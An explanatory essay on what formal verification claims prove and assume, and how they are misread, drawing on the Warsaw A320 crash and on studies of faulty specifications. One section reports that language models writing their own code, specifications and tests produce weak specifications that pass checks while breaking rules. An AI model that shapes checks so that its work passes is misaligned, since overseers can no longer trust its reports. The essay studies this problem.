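# What "formally verified" and "provably safe" claims mean, and how they are misread

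## What does "formally verified" literally say?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system, or a mathematical description of one, has a stated property. It is nearly as old as the programmable computer. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, suggest that Alan Turing published what was probably the first such proof in 1949, in "Checking a large routine". According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), formal verification remained something of a fringe pursuit for decades afterwards, largely because a proof about a sizeable program took experts years to write. Language models have greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude produced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Less than three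 weeks later, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced over three million lines of proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal.

Programmers usually check whether a program works by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. Sergey's *What We Talk about When We Talk about Formally Verified Systems* introduces the subject with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that such testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test supports a claim that begins "there exists an input", while a proof supports one that begins "for all inputs". The proof's claim is far stronger, and more has to be right for it to hold.

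### The parts of a claim

What a program does depends on how its text is interpreted when it runs. Bernardi and colleagues print almost the same four-line factorial program in two languages, OCaml and Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the OCaml version returns 458,793,068,007,522,304 and the Haskell version returns the correct answer, 265,252,859,812,191,058,636,308,480,000,000. OCaml's ordinary integers occupy a fixed number of bits and wrap round when a result gets too big, while Haskell's grow as needed. So before proving anything about a program, people have to define mathematically what its instructions do, and often what the processor and operating system do too. The proof is about this description, called the *model*. A mathematically valid proof that treated OCaml's integers as unlimited would still mislead anyone who ran the program.

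The *specification* is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must do or must never do. A *proof* is a sequence of statements that ends with the claim being proved. Each statement is either an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a valid rule. A *proof checker* is a program that rejects the proof if any step fails to follow. It checks only the steps, so the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote them.

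Written out in full, a claim of formal verification has this form: under assumptions A, model M satisfies property P for all inputs in a stated range R. In symbols,

A ⇒ for all x in R, P(x, M(x)),

where M(x) is what the model does when given x. Anthropic's result fits the pattern well. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the model consists of compiled programs running on a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The property is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. The range is inputs under 64 megabytes, delivered through 239 entry points that the libraries' testers already used for feeding in random data. Among the assumptions is that a real processor and a real Linux behave as described. Whether a library computes the right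 answer is a separate matter, which P leaves open.

The "under assumptions A" part is the easiest to lose when people repeat the claim. The programmer Hillel Wayne points out in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) that most proved properties have the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true", so if Y fails, the proof no longer guarantees X. Y typically includes the assumptions that there is enough memory, that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and that no other program interferes with the data. Any of these can stop being true long after the proof is finished.

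### A sorting routine, specified twice

The standard teaching example is a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations* builds one from two small functions. The `insert` function puts a number into its proper place in an already sorted list. The `sort` function sorts everything after the first item, then inserts the first item into the result.

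Suppose the specification is "the output is in order". The textbook turns this into three clauses. The empty list is in order. Any list with one item is in order. A longer list is in order if its first item is no greater than its second and the list from the second item onwards is in order.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the first clause, because an empty list is always in order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this, so the program is formally verified against the specification even though it is useless.

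The repair is to require that the output also contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. Under the textbook's full definition, a sorting function f is correct if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and is in order. For the input [3, 1, 3], the added requirement rules out the output [1, 3], which is in order but is missing a 3.

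| Program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | "In order" | "In order" and "same items" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | [] | satisfied | violated |
| Drops repeated items, then sorts | [1, 3] | satisfied | violated |
| Returns its input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | violated | violated |
| Tries every arrangement until one is in order | [1, 3, 3] | satisfied | satisfied |
| Insertion sort | [1, 3, 3] | satisfied | satisfied |

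For lists of whole numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one output for each input. A proof that a program always gives the outputs its specification prescribes is called a proof of *functional correctness*, and it is roughly the most anyone can prove about outputs alone.

The proof that insertion sort puts lists in order is short, and it shows how a finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs. First, if a list is in order, it is still in order after insert adds a number to it. Given the empty list, sort returns the empty list, which is in order. Now suppose sort works on every list of some length n. A list of length n + 1 is a first item followed by n others. By supposition, sort puts those n in order, and inserting the first item keeps them in order. The routine therefore works at length n + 1, and by repetition at every length. A similar argument proves the permutation clause.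 The textbook also runs the routine on one list of eleven digits and gets the right answer, but that test shows only that the routine works on that list.

Even the better specification leaves much open, including speed. A program that tries every arrangement satisfies both clauses, although 20 different items have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. Insertion sort needs roughly 500 billion comparisons for a million numbers that arrive in descending order. The textbook discusses how much time and memory an insertion takes but states that it will not prove such things. Proving them is possible, but first requires a model that counts steps and bytes.

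The theorem also doesn't rule out crashes. In the model, lists and numbers can be any size and memory never runs out. On a real machine, each item in a list adds an unfinished step to a limited area of memory, and a long enough list will exhaust it. The theorem remains true when the program crashes this way, because the model doesn't include running out of memory. The theorem does rule out running forever, because the textbook's proof tool, Rocq, accepts only functions that return a result for every input. Many other tools require a separate proof that the program finishes, and a claim of "partial correctness" means only that any output the program produces will be right.

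The three clauses might also fail to capture what people mean by "in order". The textbook gives a second definition, in which every item must be less than or equal to every later item, and includes an exercise to prove the two definitions equivalent. For a concept this simple, their equivalence is decent evidence that the clauses capture the intended meaning. Validation, which means finding out whether a specification and the system built to it are what people needed, is usually harder.

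### What the proof leaves to trust

Sergey gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code from a language people write into instructions a processor can run. The theorem is that for every valid C program and every input, interpreting the program as C gives the same result as compiling it and executing the output on an x86 processor. The theorem relies on a definition of how C behaves and a definition of how the processor behaves. Once it is proved, readers no longer have to trust the compiler, even if it is large and full of clever shortcuts, but they still have to trust the two definitions. If the definition of the processor is wrong, the theorem does not apply to the real processor.

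The *trusted base* is everything that has not been proved but must be right for the proof to hold of the real system. It includes such definitions, the proof checker, and any unproved software the system relies on. Some researchers also count the specification. In what seems the fairest short description of the method's benefit, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, says formal verification promises to reduce this base to a short list of components that people can then examine closely.

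The size of the trusted base depends on whether the proof is about source code or the compiled program. If it is about source code, the compiler stays in the trusted base. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes proofs about the compiled program, which take the compiler out of the trusted base and avoid the need to model each programming language. Keles approves of the approach but calls the remaining trusted surface "still huge", since it includes a full description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

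People worry a good deal about errors in proof checkers, though Wayne rates them as far rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. A more mundane problem is that most proof tools have a placeholder command that accepts a statement without proof, so that the author can fill in the details later. The textbook's sorting lemmas have this command where the student's proof should go, and Rocq processes the file without reporting an error.

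The *verification boundary* is the line between the code that a proof covers and the code that it does not. Large systems almost always have one. In 2011, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested eleven compilers with randomly generated programs, in a study that Sergey reprints. One was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found six errors in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not then cover. One error made a function return 0 instead of 1. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

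### The kinds of work that go under the name

People or language models can write specifications and proofs of almost any kind in *proof assistants* such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean, which check every step of the proofs. Kleppmann gives an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols as examples of what people have verified with them.

In *model checking*, a tool automatically explores every state that a model, usually a finite one, can reach and reports any that breaks the specification. *Bounded checking* does the same up to a limit on steps or input size. For the sorting routine, it might cover every list of up to six items, but it would then miss a bug that appears only in longer lists.

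Some *static analysis*, the automatic examination of a program's text, proves that a program is free of one class of error. A type checker can establish that the sorting routine returns a list of numbers rather than a piece of text, but not that the numbers are in order. The compiler for the Rust language rules out memory errors in ordinary code this way, assuming, as Wayne notes, that sections the programmer has marked "unsafe" contain none either.

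Finally, researchers analyse the *design of a protocol* without its code. They describe the messages that two parties exchange and prove, for instance, that an eavesdropper cannot work out the key. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) consider an abstract model appropriate here, as long as somebody then shows that the software conforms to it. They mention an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept out-of-date votes where the real code overwrites them, so a proof about the model might not hold for the software. The Signal result is different, since Kohli and Chaudhuri describe verifying the core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

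All of this is formal verification in good standing, and the bare phrase gives no clue as to which kind somebody has done.

### Two senses of "correct"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "correct". In everyday speech, Wayne observes, a correct program is one without bugs, and a bug is anything that makes a user complain that the program isn't working, including slowness and spelling mistakes. In formal methods, "correct" means that the code conforms to its specification. Wayne gives the example of a function called inc, presumably short for "increment", whose only specification is that it takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The code subtracts one, so any programmer who used it would call it broken, but it is provably correct in the technical sense because it meets that specification.

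Keles argues that people should stop saying "formally verifying X" and instead say "formally verifying X properties of Y", listing what is proved, what is not and what the proof assumes. The shorthand did little harm while the field was small. When researchers called CompCert a verified compiler, others could assume that the properties were worth proving, because the work had taken years, the researchers' reputations depended on it and reviewers had checked it. Even so, Keles adds, such systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has since increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. His argument does not depend on that figure, because a proof that takes an afternoon gives readers no such reason to assume that its specification is worth proving.

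The new grammar alone would not do much, because a claim can name its property and still omit its range and assumptions. Listing all three matters more than the wording. The full claim for the textbook's sorting routine is short. If the proof checker is correct and the machine runs the code as Rocq defines it, then for every finite list of natural numbers, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

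## How does verification differ from validation?

A programmer could prove the whole claim about the sorting routine and then learn that the customer wanted the largest numbers first. The proof would still be valid. Engineers usually explain the difference with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

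A proof only shows that a model meets a specification, so it can at most settle the question of verification. For validation, somebody has to look at the people who will use the system and the place where it will run.

### The definitions in the standards

Boehm's formal definitions, in a 1984 article for *IEEE Software*, are less clear than his questions. He defines verification as checking whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the finished software "to ensure compliance with software requirements". If those requirements are a written document, validation becomes a second round of verification, and neither will catch a mistake in the document. His definition of validation matches his question about it only if "requirements" means what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use.

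IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for verification and validation, mostly fixes this problem. In the standard, verification provides objective evidence that a system conforms to its requirements at each stage of development. Validation provides evidence that the system solves the right problem and satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The standard's examples of solving the right problem include modelling physical laws correctly and using the proper assumptions. ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, makes much the same distinction between meeting specified requirements and meeting the requirements of a particular intended use.

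Both standards count tests, inspections and reviews as verification, not only proof. If a maker calls its product "verified" but not "formally verified", the product may only have been tested.

People also use the two words inconsistently. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, applies both to the requirements, the design and the finished system, so engineers can verify a requirement (is it defined correctly?) as well as validate it (is it the right thing to build?). Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, warned INCOSE that "validation" was losing its distinct meaning. The talk includes a definition of validation as "ensuring compliance against an original requirement", which many people would call verification. Even Bernardi and colleagues define formal verification as "software validation carried out via formal methods".

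Engineers who simulate airflow or heat use the terms differently. They verify a simulation by checking that the code solves its equations accurately, and validate it by checking that the equations describe the real world well enough for the intended use. Patrick Roache, a specialist in such simulations, popularised the summary "solving the equations right" for verification and "solving the right equations" for validation. A simulation of a bridge can pass both checks even if the town does not need a bridge. Writing about the earth sciences in *Science* in 1994, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because such systems are open and the data about them are always incomplete. By "verify" they meant "establish as true".

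### From the program to the world

Boehm's second question combines two questions, whether engineers have the facts about the world right and whether they are pursuing the right aim. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated them in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave later summarised the paper as saying that, for requirements, the environment isn't the most important thing, "it is the only thing".

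Their scheme needs four letters. P is the program. S, the specification, describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, and it mentions only events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. K is knowledge about those surroundings that holds whatever the machine does. R, the requirement, is what people want the machine to make true out in the world. The case that a system does its job then has two steps:

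1. P satisfies S.
2. S, K ⊢ R.

The sign ⊢ means that R follows from S and K by logic alone. A proof about the program covers only the first step. Zave and Jackson also want a proof of the second step and a proof that S and K are consistent, because contradictory statements imply anything, including R. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) treats these conditions as the field's default account of when requirements work is finished. Even with all three proofs, K might be false and R might be the wrong thing to want.

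Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift. The requirement is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The control program has no direct access to the car's position. It can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. The specification is therefore limited to the motor and sensors: set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, then switch the motor off.

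That specification doesn't say where the car stops. The missing facts are in K. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for 10 inches, it will stop 1.75 inches above the floor, where people can trip over the edge. The program still satisfies its specification, and the proof is still valid.

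| | In the lift | How people find out whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| P | The control program | Prove that it satisfies S |
| S | Motor off when the floor's sensor comes on | Prove that R follows from S and K |
| K | The car coasts 8 inches | Measure the lift, and keep measuring |
| R | The car stops at the floor | Ask the people who will use and pay for the lift |

K is an empirical claim, and Jackson explains why it is harder to state reliably than the behaviour of a computer. Engineers have built computers so carefully that the programming manual is, for practical purposes, a reliable description. Nobody engineered lifts, passengers or weather to match a description that closely, and any general statement about them may have an unlimited number of exceptions. The new system can also change its surroundings. People alter their routes and habits in response to it, so a statement that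 was true when the engineers wrote it may be false a year after installation.

Choosing the requirements, R, takes judgement. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, consider a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. Their customer wants a teacher with a group of children to be able to put in all the coins first, so the requirement is only that entries never exceed payments, rather than the more obvious one that payments and entries alternate. A second requirement, that anyone who has paid can enter, is impossible to guarantee because a police cordon or the queue ahead might stop them. It has to be weakened to say only that the machine won't prevent them from entering. The turnstile itself may also be a mistake if entry should be free, and no proof can settle that.

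In 1989 Edsger Dijkstra argued that a formal specification should act as a firewall between the "correctness problem" of whether a program meets it and the "pleasantness problem" of whether anyone wants a program that does. He wanted to keep the second problem away from programmers. Michael Jackson's later essay *Engineering and Software Engineering* rejects this separation, arguing that the developers of a radiotherapy machine have to care about how staff position and restrain patients and whether they ever confuse one patient with another. Both men have a point. The firewall lets a programmer prove things about lift software without knowing anything about lifts, which Jackson's own scheme also allows, but it becomes dangerous when nobody is responsible for the pleasantness problem.

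### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. Software engineers often cite the accident as a case of correct software causing a disaster, which is roughly right but leaves out much of what happened.

The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes three means of slowing the aircraft on the ground: spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight can be catastrophic, so the aircraft's automatic systems kept the reversers and spoilers locked until sensors indicated a landing.

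| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears (at least 6,300 kg on each), or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

These conditions come from the report's technical description. Its narrative of the flight differs on one point, because it links the wheel brakes to the 72-knot figure.

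Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A weather front was crossing the airport. The tower's wind figures still indicated a slight headwind, but the aircraft landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The airspeed was about 152 knots, while the commission would have expected about 130. The left landing gear did not register contact for another nine seconds, and by then the aircraft had passed the 1,500-metre point.

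Leyman (1996) estimated the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. At 152 knots, the wings were still carrying 51.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 for each. Even a perfectly level landing at that speed would therefore have failed the test at first, with a delay that Leyman puts at about four seconds.

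The wheel-speed alternative for the spoilers was presumably meant for light landings like this one. But the tyres were worn, water covered the runway and there was little weight on the wheels, so they slid over the water without spinning up. Because the aircraft landed fast on a flooded runway, neither alternative was met at first. When the left shock absorber finally compressed, only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers opened within about two seconds and the reversers reached full power three seconds later, but the aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots.

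In Zave and Jackson's terms, R was that the slowing devices should be available on the runway and locked in flight. S was the set of conditions in the table. K was the claim that an aircraft is on the runway exactly when those conditions hold. Daniel Jackson's *a new way to think about specifications* (2018) reduces the case to three lines with a single signal, a pulse from the turning wheels. This makes the logic easy to see but leaves out the shock absorbers, which caused most of the delay.

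P seems to have been sound. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, states more firmly that the inquiry showed the braking software had worked according to its specification. The commission's findings don't include that conclusion, but its second-by-second record is consistent with it, since the spoilers and reversers activated as soon as their conditions were met.

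K was false for nine seconds. S relied on K, so it was wrong too, and a different S might have avoided the crash. According to Leyman, on the later A330 and A340, one main landing gear plus the nose gear counts as evidence of a landing, and at Warsaw the nose gear touched down three seconds after the right wheels. He calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop, and would have needed 2,745 metres with that rule and everything else unchanged.

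The commission also criticised the crew's inability to override the lock, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would add to R the requirement that pilots who know they are on the ground can use the spoilers and reversers whatever the sensors indicate. It would also let a confused pilot deploy the reversers in the air, and weighing one danger against the other is a judgement about R that cannot be settled by proof.

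One could defend the designers by adding the crew's behaviour to K, so that the conditions detect a landing *if* the pilots stay within limits. Leyman finds that the logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 extra knots and Airbus's allowed 15. The aircraft came in 29 knots above normal, and holding it to 20 would have cut the stopping distance to 2,700 metres. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the design as a contributing factor. Leyman thinks it isn't useful to look for a single cause. According to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, he was responsible for the A320's landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, so he isn't neutral, but his calculations support his view because they show that several changes would each have kept the aircraft on the runway.

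Who was to blame may be an open question, but a proof that P satisfied S would have succeeded both before and after the accident. Attempting the second step might have done more good, because somebody would have had to write down "the aircraft is on the runway exactly when these conditions hold". A test pilot or a hazard analyst could then have asked about fast landings in the rain.

### Can anyone prove that a machine works?

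The scheme treats the first step, at least, as a matter for mathematics. Some well-known critics had doubted even that.

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, looked for holes, simplified it, taught it and used the result elsewhere. They thought proofs about programs couldn't earn the same trust, because they are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to do this work. They also thought an automatic verifier wouldn't help, because a programmer who gets back thousands of lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED" has learned very little.

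Dijkstra dismissed an early version of De Millo and his colleagues' paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He thought people should develop a program and its proof together, which keeps both short enough to read. That works for small, elegant programs, but most software has never been like that. Proof checkers provide a better reply. The part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects steps can be a fairly small program. Many experts read it, and every proof run through it tests it further. The social process that De Millo and his colleagues demanded therefore happens once, for the checker, and also benefits proofs that nobody reads. Hardly anyone will ever read the three million lines about Signal's encryption, but that no longer matters for the validity of the steps.

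Human scrutiny still matters for the theorem being proved. The 1979 paper also argued that people's wishes are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal somewhere, and no proof checker covers that step. Mathematicians who work through a proof often notice that the theorem isn't quite the one they wanted. They lose that chance when a language model writes the proof and a program checks it. Keles's complaint about proofs that take an afternoon is much the same argument, applied to the specification instead of the proof.

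Brian Cantwell Smith's "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. Smith argues that every program rests on a model that leaves out nearly everything about the world, but the program acts in the whole world. Logicians have a good theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world. A "proof of correctness" therefore shows that two descriptions agree, and Smith thought "relative consistency" was a more honest name for it.

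Engineers add missing facts such as the moon to their models after every such surprise, and the models improve. This supports Smith's point, because somebody first had to learn about the moon from outside the mathematics. His argument also applies to bridges and aircraft, whose designers rely on simplified models too, so it gives no reason to prefer unproved software. Machine checking affects this criticism less than the others discussed here, because a checker would have accepted a proof about the radar software that left out the moon. Zave and Jackson's K is in effect a place to write down the assumptions about the world that worried Smith.

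James Fetzer's "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988) argued that no proof can guarantee, even in principle, how a physical computer will behave. If a proof's premises define an abstract machine, its conclusion is certain because the machine does whatever the definition says. If the premises describe a physical machine, they are claims about what chips and wires will do, which only observation can support, so the conclusion is no more certain than the observations.

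Ten prominent researchers wrote to the journal to condemn it for printing Fetzer's article. Their main complaint was that he had refuted a view nobody held, since everyone in the field knew that proofs concern models. They gave the field too much credit. In his founding paper of 1969, Tony Hoare had looked forward to confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which allows for physical breakdowns but not for an incorrect description of the hardware. The sellers of the VIPER microprocessor were also advertising it as mathematically proved, so buyers could reasonably have thought that the proof was about the chip itself. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise suggested that both sides should regard program proofs as applied mathematics, where the constant danger is mistaking the model for the thing it describes.

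Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make a physical system's behaviour certain, but this has little practical consequence. His argument counts equally against testing, since a chip that passed yesterday might fail tomorrow, and against the calculations behind any bridge. In practice, a proof's value depends on how good the evidence for its premises is, and this varies enormously. The premise that a mass-produced processor adds correctly has held through trillions of additions, while the premise that a landed A320 will press 6,300 kg on to each main landing gear had not been tested in enough fast landings on flooded runways.

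Even a proof checker runs on a physical computer, so its result depends partly on observation. Running a second checker, written by other people and on different hardware, takes some computing time but makes the risk of a wrong result very small. There is no comparably easy way to check a claim about wet runways.

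## How often does a proved specification fail to say what was meant?

Specifications also go wrong when they describe only lists and numbers, which are easier to express in logic than Warsaw's wet runway. In three studies from 2026 that compared specifications with what people had asked for, about half of the specifications were faulty. The samples came from benchmarks and experiments, so this isn't an error rate for verified software in general. But it is far too high to assume that a specification is right just because a program has been proved to meet it.

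### Vacuous, weak and unfaithful specifications

Suppose somebody asks for a function that removes the first item from a list and returns the rest. Given [3, 1, 2], it should return [1, 2]. Each specification in this table fails to capture the request.

| Fault | Specification | A program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | If the list has fewer than zero items, the output is the list without its first item | Any program at all |
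| Too weak | The output is one item shorter than the input | One that returns [0, 0] |
| Unfaithful | The output is the list without its last item | One that returns [3, 1] |

A correct program also satisfies the vacuous and the weak specification, so a successful proof would not reveal the problem. With the unfaithful specification, the proof would fail and alert the programmer, unless the code contained the same mistake.

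Vacuity usually comes from the word "if". In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The standard example concerns an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several components may use a shared connection. Its specification is "every request is eventually granted", which logicians write as

G(request → F grant),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". Suppose that, through a slip, the engineers' model of the surroundings never sends a request. The formula is then true, and it would be equally true of a circuit that never grants anything. The model checker reports success either way.

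In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an efficient way to detect formulas that pass for a trivial reason. A tool replaces part of the formula with something impossible and runs the check again. In G(request → F grant), for example, it replaces "F grant" with "false", which gives G(request → false). That can hold only if no request ever occurs, so if the altered formula also passes, the original passed trivially. If the altered formula fails, the checker produces a run that contains a request, and engineers can look at how the circuit handled it. Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

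Language models now make the same mistake. In an experiment described in *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a model translated the requirements for a hardware queue into logic. One requirement forbids the sender to add items while the queue is full. The model turned this rule into an assumption, and a vacuity check then showed that two of the translated properties could never be triggered, presumably because they concerned additions to a full queue.

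Weak specifications are harder to spot because they do rule out some programs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the part that recognises repeated requests, the verifier still accepted the program. In a payment system, such a change could charge a customer twice for resending a request. The paper also reports that IronSpec, an earlier tool for testing specifications, found ten faults in six verified Dafny systems. Each fault let an incorrect program through the verifier.

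The unfaithful specification in the table comes from a benchmark in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It is precise, since it determines every item of the output, but it calls for removing the wrong end of the list. Checking only for vagueness will miss this error.

### Counting the faults

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean. Each task has an English description and a human-written reference specification, which serves as the correct answer. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI systems on the tasks and examined the cases where the systems objected to the benchmark itself. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. Many were too permissive. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check with automatically generated tests had flagged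 only 18 entries.

Another 13 descriptions had a defensible reading that differed from the reference. CLEVER accepts an AI-written specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to the reference, so it rejects reasonable specifications based on the other reading. It can also accept useless specifications. If no program could satisfy either the reference or the AI's version, the two are logically equivalent, and the equivalence can be proved.

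Shashank's hardware study tested specifications written by language models. The written requirements for its four components, including the queue and an arbiter, contained planted contradictions and ambiguities. For each component, two separate instances of Claude Sonnet 5.5 translated the requirements into logic. All 98 results were well formed, but only 44 (45%) were equivalent to the intended reading, which was fixed beforehand. The others differed over timing, conditions or how to resolve a conflict. Anyone who relied on proofs of these properties would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%) as holding. Cleaner requirements would probably have produced a better match, although real requirements documents contain contradictions too.

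*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real issues from Python projects, which programmers had described in ordinary and often vague English. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a formal specification of each fix, and other AI systems then attacked the specifications, for example by looking for a wrong program that would satisfy them. Only 56% survived. The most common fault was a specification that constrained only part of the required behaviour. The paper's breakdown implies a pass rate below half, since it gives failure rates of 51% for issues that the model resolved and 92% for issues that it didn't.

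The largest count covers only whether a specification allows more than one output for some permitted input. Silva and colleagues call such a specification *weak*. They examined 3,910 verified Dafny methods (roughly, functions) from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. One method works out how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative.

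Weakness in this sense isn't always a fault. A route planner may return any of several equally short routes, and its specification should allow all of them. The 85% is therefore not an error rate comparable to the other figures. It is more worrying that people who were looking for weak specifications often missed them. The ladder specification was labelled "strong" in its benchmark. Silva and colleagues contradicted 20 of the 218 labels in the hand-labelled benchmark, and 19 of those were weak specifications labelled strong. In the other benchmark they contradicted 618 of 3,692 labels.

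None of these samples consists of verified software in use. For such software there are only counts of the faults found, such as IronSpec's ten in six systems, and nobody knows how many the searches missed. People who spend years on a proof probably write specifications more carefully than people who write benchmark exercises, but IronFleet's specification was written by experts and still left out exactly-once execution.

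### When one model writes the code, the specification and the proof

If one person writes a program and another writes its specification, a misreading of the request by either will usually make the two conflict, and the proof will fail. A language model that writes both can put the same misreading into each, and the proof will succeed. Weak specifications are also easier to prove, so a process that runs until the verifier accepts something will tend to produce them.

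Shashank tested the first danger by asking three language models for a function that calculates what a shop should charge. One rule makes shipping free from $50. Another requires that adding items never lowers the charge. A basket worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, and a basket worth $50.00 costs $50.00, so the two rules can't both hold. Each model noticed the conflict and resolved it differently. They wrote between 134 and 745 tests apiece, and their code passed all of them while breaking one of the rules. In each of the study's nine other tasks with planted conflicts, all three models resolved the conflict identically, so asking a second model would have added little. The models checked their code with tests instead of proofs, but a proof has the same weakness if the model also wrote the specification.

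Wayne describes an extreme case in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026). An AI-written specification for a program that shares security data lets a computer import data if the data is signed or the policy allows unsigned data. It then lists two properties to check, that no computer can import unsigned data when the policy forbids it and that every computer can import signed data. Both follow from the definition of a permitted import, so they would hold whatever the rest of the program did. The file didn't compile, which suggests nobody had run it. Wayne found almost the same fault in nearly every AI-written specification he looked at. He warned in March 2026 that the article might be "laughably obsolete by June".

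Newer models do seem to write specifications with more content. Those that failed Ma and colleagues' audit typically constrained part of the code's behaviour rather than just restating a definition. But proving its fixes helped Opus 4.8 only when Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, in which case the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification and prove its fix against it, it resolved no more issues than it did without one.

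People aren't obviously better than AI systems at writing specifications. People wrote the faulty references in CLEVER, and AI systems found the faults. On the same tasks, the three systems wrote specifications that were acceptable readings for 87.0% to 98.8% of entries, depending on the system. The systems made most of those judgements themselves, with some inspection by Sosso and colleagues, so the figures may be too high. The tasks were also short and fairly plain, unlike Shashank's hardware documents. Even so, for simple functions a current model may well write a better specification than a hurried programmer would. But someone who leaves all the writing to the model loses the chance for a second reader to disagree with its interpretation.

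### Ways to check a specification

One remedy is to translate the specification back into English. Amster and colleagues' tool gives a language model the formal specification without the original request, and the model describes in plain English what the specification guarantees. The tool withholds the request because a model that has just read "remove the front element" may describe the specification as doing that even if it doesn't. A second model then compares the description with the request. For the wrong-end specification, the first model wrote that the output contains all elements except the last, and the second model flagged the discrepancy.

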